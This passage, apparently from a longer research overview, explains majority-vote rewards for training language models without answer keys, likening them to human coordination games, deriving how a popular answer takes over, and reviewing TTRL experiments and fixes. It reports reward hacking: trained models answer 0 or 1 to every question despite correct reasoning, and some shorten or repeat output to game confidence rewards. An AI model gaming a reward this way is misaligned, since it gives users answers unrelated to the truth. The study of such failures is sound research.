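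They recognized that rewarding agreement creates a coordination game. In their example, three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and each is an equilibrium. The answer of 500 million becomes the only equilibrium if everybody knows that at least one forecaster will always do the serious modeling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same number. The other two must then do the modeling to match that person.

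Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which forecasters report exactly what their own research tells them. It resembles Morris and Shin's model of public and private signals, but with no public signal. Setting $a=0$ in the formula for the weight on private information gives

$$w = \frac{b(1-r)}{0+b(1-r)} = 1,$$

so forecasters put all the weight on their own evidence as long as they care at least slightly about accuracy. With a public signal, such as a widely quoted estimate, some of that weight would move to it.

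Researchers tested the method on questions that did have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. All received $5. In one group, the five people closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In a second, the prizes went to those closest to a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. In a control group, a lottery decided who won the same prizes.

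| Group | Median error score | Median minutes spent | Median sources per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | 37.1 | 1.00 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | 41.5 | 1.50 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | 43.8 | 1.35 |

People who tried to match the panel were as accurate as those who tried to match reality, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave around their best guesses, those who tried to match reality did slightly better than those who tried to match the panel (−0.61 against −0.51). Lower error scores are better, and one unit is the standard deviation of the lottery group's scores.

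The choice of target explains much of this success. The panel was separate from the people trying to match it, and its members competed for prizes based on actual outcomes. The 428 participants could not change the panel's forecasts, so they could not profit by all saying 0. The instructions also described superforecasters as unusually accurate and good at avoiding bias, so an ordinary participant could best guess their answers by making a careful forecast. The results suggest that participants did this. Their median forecast for the maximum temperature in New York was 76°F, close to the 77°F from the group scored on outcomes, while the panel's median was 82°F.

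Lehmann therefore argues that the experiment did not really test the proposal, in which two groups of similar skill predict each other. People may have less reason to treat their equals' answers as a stand-in for the truth, and skilled forecasters may be better at colluding. Lehmann also describes a study of Australian box office forecasts in which people earned more for being close to the median forecast. Their forecasts were better than random guesses but much less accurate than those they made on other questions, where they were scored on actual revenue. Because the questions differed, some of this gap may be due to difficulty.

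### Two groups of equals

Karger and colleagues ran a tournament with two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters in August 2020. Over two weeks, each team estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the 2020 total. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

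This shows that the method can produce agreement, but not that the ranking was right, because nobody can observe what the policies would have done. Both teams read the same news and epidemiological models, which could have led them to similar rankings even without the bonus. Later research supported the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but only weakly supported the high rank of stay-at-home orders. However, the studies defined these orders in different ways.

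The forecasts of total deaths were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, with a 95 percent chance of fewer than 300,000, but deaths that year were already close to 317,000 by the end of September. These were hard questions, and no comparison group scored on outcomes answered them.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though they put the average difference at only 15 percent. When asked for reasons, seven chose the statement that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three thought they had information that the other team lacked. So some forecasters followed a shared number or left out information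 they thought the other team lacked, even though they had been selected for their interest in accuracy.

Karger and colleagues expected the second problem and proposed large teams as a solution. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. But one person's discovery hardly moves a median, so that person also has to share it with teammates, and they have to believe it.

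A later tournament on existential risk asked forecasters to predict one another's forecasts because the true answers may not be known for decades. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, while the worst put it at 7 percent. For experts in the subject, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. The paper suggests that the better predictors understood their opponents' arguments better, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view can predict the group well without understanding anyone's arguments, even if that view is wrong.

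### What made the difference

These experiments differ too much to show how much each condition matters, but they suggest first checking whether players have a better way to match than finding the truth. In the ESP Game, players only had to look at the image. The truth was just as easy to see in the candy game, but always answering "gummy bears" produced more matches. A visible history or a payment table can lead players to expect others to follow such a rule.

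Repeated play with the same people gave groups time to find the rule, although they didn't always need it. When M&M's paid more, about a third of the players claimed them in every round. When the two candies paid the same, more players began by reporting honestly, but many of them later stopped. Gao and colleagues suggest changing the groups after every round to separate the effect of the payment from that of a shared history.

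Paying people to agree can discourage or encourage effort. In Jain and Parkes's model, players who want a quick match on any word have a reason to think less. Forecasters who have to match a careful panel have a reason to do research, and those in Karger and colleagues' study spent as much time as participants scored on outcomes. It is harder to get people to share private knowledge, because someone who recognizes the lynx gains nothing from saying so unless the people they must match are likely to recognize it too.

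The best and worst results differ most clearly in who set the target. The 17 superforecasters gave their answers independently of the people trying to match them. In the candy game, each group's own claims determined which claim earned money, so every player who switched to gummy bears made switching more attractive to the rest. A majority-vote reward works like the candy game in this respect, because the answers submitted for the reward also determine which answer earns it.

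## How a majority-vote reward changes a model's answers

Suppose a developer uses a majority-vote reward to train the model that answers "Sydney" in 70 percent of its rollouts, using only the question about Australia. The model produces eight rollouts, six ending in "Sydney" and two in "Canberra". "Sydney" is the majority answer, so its six rollouts each get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.75 gives each "Sydney" rollout an advantage of +0.25 and each "Canberra" rollout −0.75. The update makes "Sydney" more likely and "Canberra" less likely. With a gold label, the advantages would have been −0.25 for "Sydney" and +0.75 for "Canberra", and the update would have had the opposite effect.

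The next round starts from the changed policy, so "Sydney" is even more likely to win the vote. Fewer rounds also change the policy over time, because the advantages are all zero when all eight rollouts agree. When the policy answers "Sydney" 70 percent of the time, about 6 percent of groups are unanimous for it, compared with about 66 percent when it answers "Sydney" 95 percent of the time. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer therefore changes slowly in either direction.

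### The best response to one vote

To find out how far a single vote could move the policy, He and colleagues hold its result fixed and look for the policy that does best against it. If only the reward mattered, that policy would say "Sydney" every time. But they include a penalty for moving away from the old policy, so the best new policy $p$ maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)},$$

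where $r(a)$ is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull toward the old policy. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot increase the total. This means that $r(a)-\beta\log\frac{p(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}$ has the same value for every answer. Setting the values for "Sydney" and "Canberra" equal gives

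$$1-\beta\log\frac{p(S)}{p_{\text{old}}(S)} = 0-\beta\log\frac{p(C)}{p_{\text{old}}(C)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p(S)}{p(C)} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{old}}(S)}{p_{\text{old}}(C)}.$$

The best response therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The probabilities of the losing answers all shrink by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same.

The odds of "Sydney" start at 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33. With $\beta=1$, each round that "Sydney" wins multiplies them by about 2.72. If "Sydney" wins every vote and each new policy becomes the old policy for the next round, the probabilities change as follows.

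| Round | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In practice, each update moves the model only part of the way toward the best response before it draws new rollouts and takes another vote. The model therefore reaches the same end point, but more slowly. If each update covered a tenth of the distance, "Sydney" would rise from 0.70 to 0.72 in the first round and take 13 rounds to reach 0.86.

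### When one answer takes over

He and colleagues prove that the plurality answer's share approaches 1, assuming that the answer that wins the first vote wins every later vote and that each update makes real progress. The main statement of the theorem defines progress only as a rise in the winner's share every round, but a share could keep rising and still level off at 80 percent. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best response.

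The convergence is geometric, so the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. With $\beta=1$, that factor would be $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37, if every update reached the best response, and about 0.94 if each update covered a tenth of the distance to it. Reasoning can remain varied at the end because the rollouts that reach the winning answer keep their original proportions to one another.

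To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on single problems from MATH-500, using 1,024 rollouts per vote so that chance would hardly affect the result. On four problems, the most common answer started with 7 to 15 percent of the rollouts, stayed the most common throughout, and had at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps. On one problem, its share rose from 13 percent to 39 percent after ten steps and 91 percent after twenty. An answer that started with less than 10 percent of the rollouts could therefore take over almost completely, as long as every other answer was rarer.

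They also trained separately on each of 25 problems with a related reward, which is higher for rollouts whose text the model assigns high probability. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's top answer was correct. In two cases the top answer went from wrong to right, and in one it went from right to wrong. This reward doesn't use a vote, so the result supports the general idea of sharpening (training that moves probability onto answers the model was already most likely to give) more than the theorem itself.

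We don't need to assume a stable winner if the policy follows the average result of all possible votes. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that such a policy converges to its most probable initial answer, as long as every answer starts with a nonzero probability and one starts strictly ahead of the rest. The theorem does not cover training on individual votes, where the winner can change by chance.

The result also depends on the old policy. He et al. reset it every round, but developers often penalize distance from a fixed copy of the original model. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) analyze this case in *SIMIT*. With $\beta=1$, the probability of "Sydney" would rise to 0.86 in the first round and stay there, because every later best response starts again from 0.70. The correct minority would therefore lose probability only in the first round.

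In practice, this protection is very weak. Hwang and Hwang report that the original version of TTRL, the method that introduced this reward, used a penalty coefficient of 0.001. At that strength, the best response would multiply the odds by $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. The learning rate and the number of steps keep a policy from moving that far, and the penalty adds almost nothing.

### When chance decides the vote

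A vote with few rollouts can easily go against the more probable answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability $q$ and one wrong answer otherwise. With an odd number of votes $N$, the correct answer wins with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}q^k(1-q)^{N-k}.$$

Each term is the chance of exactly $k$ correct votes, and the sum covers every case in which correct votes outnumber wrong ones. If $q=0.45$, the correct answer wins the majority 34.6 percent of the time with 15 rollouts and 21.2 percent of the time with 63. "Canberra", with $q=0.30$, would win 5 percent of the time with 15 rollouts and less than 0.1 percent of the time with 63.

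If the answer a model gives most often is wrong, a less common answer can still win the vote by chance, but this is less likely in a larger vote. Even in small votes, the reward works against less common answers on average. *Co-RL* shows that with two answers and an odd number of votes, the reward on average raises an answer's probability if it is above one half and lowers it if it is below. At exactly one half, the expected change is zero, but a slight lean either way tends to grow.

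A lucky win matters more when updates are large. With $\beta=1$ and a full best response, a single win would raise the correct answer's probability from 45 to 69 percent. It would then win about 94 percent of later 15-rollout votes. When updates are small, the outcome depends on many early votes.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the chance that the runner-up eventually wins. They first treat each answer as having its own adjustable score, and measure the initial gap $g$ between the top two by the logarithm of their odds. If the gap is small, the runner-up's chance is approximately

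$$\Pr\!\left(Z > \frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal random variable, $\eta$ is the size of each update, and $\sigma$ measures the noise that accumulates from the votes. In a simulated question with ten options, votes of eight rollouts and $\eta=0.02$, the runner-up won in 30 percent of runs. According to the formula, updates a quarter of that size would reduce its chance to about 15 percent. Smaller updates average over more votes before the race is decided, so they favor the answer that was ahead at the start.

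The leading answer usually stops changing long before it dominates. When Hwang and colleagues trained language models on multiple-choice questions, they called a question decided once an answer reached 95 percent. They continued training on 1,792 decided questions, and the leading answer never changed on any of them. The theorem by He and colleagues therefore describes the later stages well, but it can predict the wrong winner when two answers start close together.

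Besides bad luck, a leading answer can also lose because a neural network uses the same parameters to score several answers. Suppose a few rollouts say "Melbourne", and lowering that answer's score also lowers the score of "Sydney" but not of "Canberra". Each time "Melbourne" loses a vote, "Canberra" gains on "Sydney". Hwang and colleagues measured these connections between answers before training and used them to predict which answer would win each question. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual results. When they ignored the connections, their formula fit only if they assumed the updates were 12 to 40 times larger than they really were.

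### Training as a coordination game

The graded reward scores each rollout by the share of other rollouts that agree with it, so an answer's average reward equals its probability. This matches exactly the expected winnings in a game where players try to give the same answer. An answer with probability 0.70 earns an average reward of 0.70, and a player who gives an answer chosen by 70% of players can expect to win $0.70 if matching a random partner pays one dollar.

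Hwang and Hwang show that training on this reward follows the equation that evolutionary game theorists use for a pure coordination game. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(p_i - S), \qquad S=\sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $S$ is the chance that two rollouts match, which is also the average reward. This holds for an idealized form of training called natural policy gradient. Ordinary policy gradient moves at different speeds but has the same stable outcomes. In biology, the equation describes a population in which types that do better than average become more common.

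For the question about Australia, the average reward is $S=0.70^2+0.30^2=0.58$. The reward for "Sydney" is 0.12 above average, so its share grows, while the reward for "Canberra" is 0.28 below average, so its share shrinks. With more than two answers, the second most popular answer can also gain at first. If three answers have shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent, $S$ is 0.345, so the shares of the top two grow and the third shrinks. As this happens, the average reward rises above the reward for the second answer, and its share then shrinks too.

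The equation has the same equilibria as the game, including the unstable even split. The starting probabilities determine which answer the policy reaches. Without noise, it is always the answer that was most probable at the start.

### Keeping other answers alive

Developers can try to prevent this with exploration, which here means any addition to the training that keeps probability spread over many answers. Hwang and Hwang analyze a simple kind that pulls the policy toward giving all $n$ answers equal probability:

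$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(p_i - S) + c\left(\frac1n - p_i\right).$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the strength of the pull. If there are at least three answers, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

$$c=\frac1n \qquad\text{and}\qquad c=\frac{n}{4(n-1)}.$$

For ten answers, the two thresholds for $c$ are 0.100 and 0.278. Below 0.100, almost every starting policy ends with more than half of the probability on the initial plurality answer. Above 0.278, every policy ends with ten equally likely answers, so the model guesses at random. Between the thresholds, either outcome is possible. If one answer starts with 20 percent and the others are equal, $c$ must be above 0.178 to prevent that answer from taking over, and if it starts with 30 percent, $c$ must be above 0.233. A smaller $c$ is therefore enough early in training, before the leading answer's share has grown.

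When one answer takes over, its final probability $M$ satisfies $c=\frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$. For ten answers and $c=0.05$, the leader ends with about 95 percent, and each of the other nine has about half a percent. A correct answer that began as a strong runner-up ends with the same probability as an answer that was rare at the start, because the pull toward equality does not depend on how popular the losing answers once were.

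With only two answers, both thresholds are 0.5. At $c=0.2$, "Sydney" rises from 70 to 89 percent. At $c=0.45$, it falls to 66 percent but still leads, and when $c$ is above 0.5, the two answers approach 50 percent each. No value of $c$ puts "Canberra" ahead, because it would first have to become exactly as likely as "Sydney". This kind of exploration treats all answers alike, so two equally likely answers change at the same rate and stay equal. Running the equation backward shows that they must also have been equal at the start, which contradicts the 70–30 split. The same argument applies to any reward and exploration that depend only on how often answers occur, although it ignores noise in the votes and the effects of shared parameters.

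The majority-vote reward has the same three ranges but different thresholds. Hwang and Hwang calculate thresholds of 0.363 and 0.766 for ten answers and groups of 16, when one answer leads and the rest are equal. The lower threshold is more than 300 times the penalty coefficient in the original TTRL. That penalty also pulls toward the original model rather than toward equal probabilities, and the original model may already favor the wrong answer.

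Hwang and Hwang also tested exploration on a small mathematics model, using 128 MATH-500 problems. They chose the problems so that the model's initial plurality answer was wrong on about half of them. Because the answers were not limited to a list, they used a bonus for rare answers: the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, multiplied by 0.6. In a group of eight where seven agree, each of the seven earns

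$$1+0.6\log\tfrac87\approx1.08,$$

while the one that differs earns $0.6\log 8\approx1.25$. The rare answer earns more, so the update raises its probability and keeps the group from becoming unanimous. The two rewards are equal when the coefficient is $1/\log 7$, or about 0.51.

The table shows results averaged over six runs of 200 steps each. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, and maj@k is the chance that the majority vote of $k$ samples is correct.

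| Measure | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| maj@32 | 53.7% | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| pass@32 | 81.6% | 56.1% | 71.0% |

Compared with the majority vote alone, the bonus raised pass@32 by about 15 points and lowered pass@1 by about 12. It kept more correct answers among the samples but removed nearly all the improvement in single answers. The result of the vote hardly differed, as expected from the symmetry argument. On problems where no answer dominated at the start, one answer made up at least 95 percent of the samples in 73 percent of cases after training without the bonus, compared with fewer than 1 percent with it.

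It also mattered when the bonus was added. GRPO divides advantages by the spread of the group's rewards, which is small when nearly all rollouts agree. In a group of eight with one dissenter, this roughly triples the advantage of matching. The division scales up the bonus too, but only if the bonus is added first. When the bonus was added after the division, with the same coefficient of 0.6, the policy collapsed almost as often as with no bonus.

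A correct answer among the samples is useful only if something can pick it out. Hwang and Hwang used a separate model that scores the steps of a solution to select one of 32 samples. The selected answer was correct on 56.9 percent of problems when the samples came from a model trained with the bonus, and 52.6 percent when they came from one trained without it. Samples from the model before training gave 60.3 percent, so the bonus offset only part of the loss.

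Changing the winner requires a signal that treats answers differently. *CoRE* (2026) chooses which answer to reward based on how many rollouts give each answer and how similar those rollouts are. If 8 rollouts give the correct answer and 24 give a wrong one, the correct answer wins when its rollouts are at least 3.3 times as similar to one another as the wrong ones are. The required ratio is lower if the model is more confident in the correct rollouts. This method can let a correct minority answer win, but it favors the wrong answer when the wrong rollouts are more similar and the model is more confident in them, as may happen if they all repeat a familiar mistake.

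### Selection without guesses about others

People choose a focal answer because they expect others to choose it. A majority-vote update doesn't require the model to have such an expectation, so "focal" is the wrong word if it implies reasoning about other players. In a rollout, the model can try to name the capital of Australia correctly without considering the answers in other rollouts. The program counts the answers afterward, and the update makes the frequent ones more frequent.

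It fits the outcome better, because training leads the policy to the same equilibrium that players reach by guessing what others will say. Hwang and Hwang make a closer connection for the graded reward combined with an entropy bonus, which is another way to encourage exploration and rewards a policy for spreading its probability across answers. The policies where training can settle are the equilibria that economists calculate for imperfect players in the matching game, who usually choose the answer with the highest payoff but sometimes choose another.

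The two processes can still pick different answers. In the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, people who picked freely favored 7 and blue, while people trying to match each other favored 1 and red. A policy that started with the free choices would usually settle on 7 and blue, because the reward strengthens whichever answer is already most common. The reward cannot favor 1 on the grounds that a partner could work it out. In this respect, training has no counterpart to team reasoning and resembles the simplest theory of focal points, in which everyone copies the most popular pick.

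Training can also make a model converge on an answer that does not stand out. A policy with three equally likely answers will settle on one, because chance gives one of them an early lead and every later rollout comes from the updated parameters. This resembles a group developing a convention through repeated play, whereas two strangers choosing once among three identical options could match only by luck.

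A model might also learn to guess the answers other rollouts will give. If rollouts that contain such a guess match the others more often, they earn more reward and become more likely. The same applies to any other habit that helps answers match. The models of training described here track only final answers, so they leave this out. Finding out whether it happens requires examining the reasoning in the rollouts, because answer frequencies alone can't show it.

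The woman who says Sydney to win a dollar still knows that the capital is Canberra, and can say so as soon as the game is over. Training, however, changes the model's policy, so the model continues to answer "Sydney" after the reward for agreement ends.

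## What training on majority votes has produced

Majority-vote rewards attracted attention because they raised test scores without an answer key. The work began in April 2025 with TTRL, a method by Zuo and colleagues that trains a model on the questions it will be tested on, without the answers. On AIME 2024, 30 problems from a difficult American high-school competition, TTRL roughly tripled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics.

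### Higher scores without an answer key

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced similar gains in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which applied TTRL to three general-purpose models. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 77.2 to 81.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 52.9 to 89.1 percent for Qwen3-4B. A majority vote cannot reward a correct answer that never appears among the rollouts, and the Llama model scored zero on AIME 2025 both before and after training.

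The largest of these gains probably overstates how much the model learned. On problems from the AMC, an easier competition, Lin and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B at 19.3 percent before training and 71.4 percent after. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a model of the same name at about 65 percent on a similar set of AMC problems before any training. The low starting score therefore seems due in large part to the set-up, which cut off responses at 3,072 tokens (roughly 2,000 words). A model can gain many points just by learning to finish within the limit and to put its answer where the grading program checks.

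A comparison with gold labels is more informative, because training on correct answers teaches the same habits. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competitions not in the training data. With each training set, the model trained on majority votes was, at its best, about twice as accurate as the original. With two of the sets, it matched the best results from gold labels. With the third, DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 percent of the accuracy that gold labels eventually produced.

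### Rise and fall

On DAPO, accuracy on the test competitions peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model trained on gold labels continued to improve. The reward jumped upward when accuracy began to fall, and the model's output abruptly diverged from the original model's. Accuracy also fell on an easier set of 12,000 problems when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

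He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the fall. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no labels. One was the majority vote, and the other four rewarded the model for being confident in its own text. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, but in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model's responses became too short, because each added word lowers that probability. Two rewards for low uncertainty led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the most stable rewards, and the model trained with it had not collapsed after one pass through the data.

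Varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for drifting from the original model and the number of rollouts changed when accuracy fell, but nearly every run ended with a decline. In a longer run that combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their comparison of models suggests a weaker conclusion. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what an answer key would give. It fell close to zero within 40 updates for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and within 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a Qwen model that had previously trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, it stayed above 80 percent for the whole run. It might have fallen in a longer run, but the starting model clearly makes a large difference.

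They also propose using the time a model takes to collapse when trained on majority votes as a quick test of whether it will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more from training on gold labels. They say the test needs no labels, but they define collapse as reward accuracy below 1 percent, and measuring that requires an answer key.

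When a model's test score falls, the model might be giving its old mistakes more often, or it might have stopped answering the questions. Telling these apart requires looking at the answers.

### One answer for every question

After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues answered 1 to every question. One problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, and the correct answer is 8. Before training, the model began a sensible solution by working out that the largest number it needed to square was 44. After training, its entire response was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1.

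In a similar case, the model could still work out the solution. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first but collapsed after about 500 updates. The paper includes two of its responses from update 846. The first problem was how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. The second was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The model derived the right formula and again answered 0.

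Both responses received the full reward because every rollout on each question ended in 0. A rollout that ended in 68.4 would have been correct but received no reward. The program that counts votes reads only the final answer, so the reward was no lower when that answer contradicted the model's reasoning.

These cases support the most serious of the three claims about agreement rewards, that training can create a consensus with no relation to the truth. Answering 0 to a question about how much sugar to put in water resembles claiming gummy bears in the candy experiment, where players matched by making the same claim whatever they had received. It does not reflect a popular misconception. Neither paper tests why the models settled on 0 and 1. Both answers are short and common in mathematics problems, so they may have had a small lead on many questions at once.

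Of the models that Rahman and colleagues trained with majority votes, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized for mathematics, kept its gains, and it did so on both mathematics and science questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became less accurate at mathematics even as its reward increased.

### Preventing collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same point, so stopping there kept most of the gain. This method does require some gold labels.

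They also tried taking the vote only once, using the original model's majority answers as labels for the whole run. Training became much more stable, and the best results were about as good as with repeated votes. This makes sense because the labels differ from question to question, so a model that answers 1 to everything no longer matches them. Forecasters paid to match a separate panel also had a fixed target. But fixed labels do not remove mistakes that were already popular. If the original model's majority answer is "Sydney", every later update still rewards "Sydney".

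Another option is to train only on easier questions. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's answers agreed most often, which can be selected without labels. The model did not collapse in three passes, and its accuracy was close to that from training with gold labels on the full set. A second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also remained stable on the easy questions. The average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, so further agreement could add little reward, which may be why the model did not drift toward a constant answer. Shafayat and colleagues note that longer training could still cause a collapse.

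Whether the model collapses also depends on the number of training questions. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 updates each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 questions and collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the runs with 32 and 512 questions from three random starting points gave the same results. With 32 questions, the model's rollouts soon agreed on every question, and unanimous groups produce no further updates. With thousands of questions, new ones keep arriving on which the rollouts still disagree, and giving the same answer to every question becomes the easier way to raise the reward.

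This helps explain why early reports on TTRL were so favorable. AIME has 30 problems a year, and collapse is least likely when a model trains on so few questions. Collapse is a greater risk for a developer who wants to train on a large stream of unlabeled questions.

Before training on majority votes, Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B to imitate worked solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems. Majority voting then produced modest gains. The gains were considerably larger when the model had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Models that imitated only the final write-ups, without the reasoning that led to them, did not benefit. The method still depends partly on gold labels, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer.

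### What happens to individual questions

Gains on some questions can offset losses on others in a test average, so Lin and colleagues recorded each model's accuracy on each question throughout training. They called a question "learned" if accuracy rose from below 15 percent to at least 50 percent, and "degraded" if it started at 50 percent or more and fell by over 20 points. Across their three models, on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 21.6 percent of questions degraded and 0.7 percent were learned.

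The definitions make this contrast look starker than it is. A question on which accuracy rises from 30 to 90 percent does not count as learned, but one on which it drops by just over 20 points can count as degraded. The average also combines models with very different results. On MATH-500, 53.8 percent of questions degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B.

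The figures for Llama are hard to reconcile with its higher reported test score of 52.1 percent. Only 2.8 percent of the MATH-500 questions were reliably right from start to finish, and accuracy on the degraded questions fell by 63 points on average. Even if every question ended at the highest accuracy that these figures and the category definitions allow, the average would be below 45 percent. The test score may come from an earlier point in training, before most of the drop in accuracy.

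Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to popular wrong answers that crowd out correct ones. On the MATH-500 questions that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58 percent of the votes early in training, but by the final third it almost never won. They call the period before the correct answer disappears the "extinction window".

This differs somewhat from the example of Sydney and Canberra, where the wrong answer was ahead from the start. A question can degrade only if the model was initially right at least half the time, so training on that question alone should usually have made the correct answer more common. When He and colleagues trained on single problems with a confidence reward, a right answer turned wrong only once. Something else must have overturned so many correct majorities in Llama, and updates on other questions are a likely cause.

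Two further details fit this explanation. Among questions that Llama reliably or mostly answered correctly at the start, about 95 percent degraded on MATH-500, a third on the smaller AMC set, and one in five on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. We would expect this pattern if questions interfere with each other more in larger sets, although the sets also differ in difficulty. Lin et al. also used no penalty for drifting from the original model and updated it after very small batches, which He et al. found bring on collapse sooner.

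The degraded questions are therefore better evidence that training can replace a correct consensus with a wrong one than that it entrenches old mistakes. Entrenchment is more likely among the 36.4 percent of MATH-500 questions that Llama got wrong throughout. But these include some questions with a popular wrong answer and others on which Llama's wrong answers were scattered.

### Protecting minority answers

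To slow these losses, Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard, which tracks how often the winning answer to each question changes. While the winner is still changing, the method reduces its reward and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once a contested question appears to have settled, the method skips most updates on it. In the Australian example, "Canberra" has enough votes to qualify for the small reward, but would receive it only while the winning answer kept changing.

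They compared this with two other fixes. SCOPE weights votes by the model's confidence in each step of its reasoning. CoVerRL trains the model to solve problems and check solutions, then uses the checks to filter the winning answers. The table shows average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
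| Majority vote | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| Minority rewards only | 27.6% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |
| CoVerRL | 27.6% | 43.3% | 58.0% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |

TTRL-Guard raised the average by 2 to 5 points over the plain majority vote. Its effect on individual questions was larger. For Llama on MATH-500, the share of questions with a marked loss of accuracy, including some that started below 50 percent, fell from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. The most striking result is Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 15.6 to 24.1 percent on AIME 2025, but with only 30 problems, that is two or three more correct answers.

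The reward for minority answers has to remain small because any answer with enough votes qualifies, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy fell when Lin and colleagues gave these answers more weight. TTRL-Guard also helps little when a model almost never finds the correct answer. On AIME 2024, Llama's answers to 73.3 percent of the questions stayed wrong with TTRL-Guard, compared with 76.7 percent without it.

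### Correcting a wrong majority

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains models on pairs of rollouts, one that agrees with the majority and one that does not. A close vote might have come out differently with another sample, so the method reduces its effect on training. It does this by giving more weight to pairs in which the model already prefers the majority's rollout, because those pairs change the model less. Over six benchmarks and five models, the method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations.

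This kind of caution can limit the damage from unlucky votes, but it does nothing about a mistake that most rollouts share. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer with a large majority looks as reliable as a correct one. Detecting such an error requires information from outside the vote.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses the results of running code as evidence when counting votes, so a minority answer that the code supports can beat a more common one. This helps most when the mistake is in a calculation, and it will not correct a false belief about a fact such as the name of a capital city.

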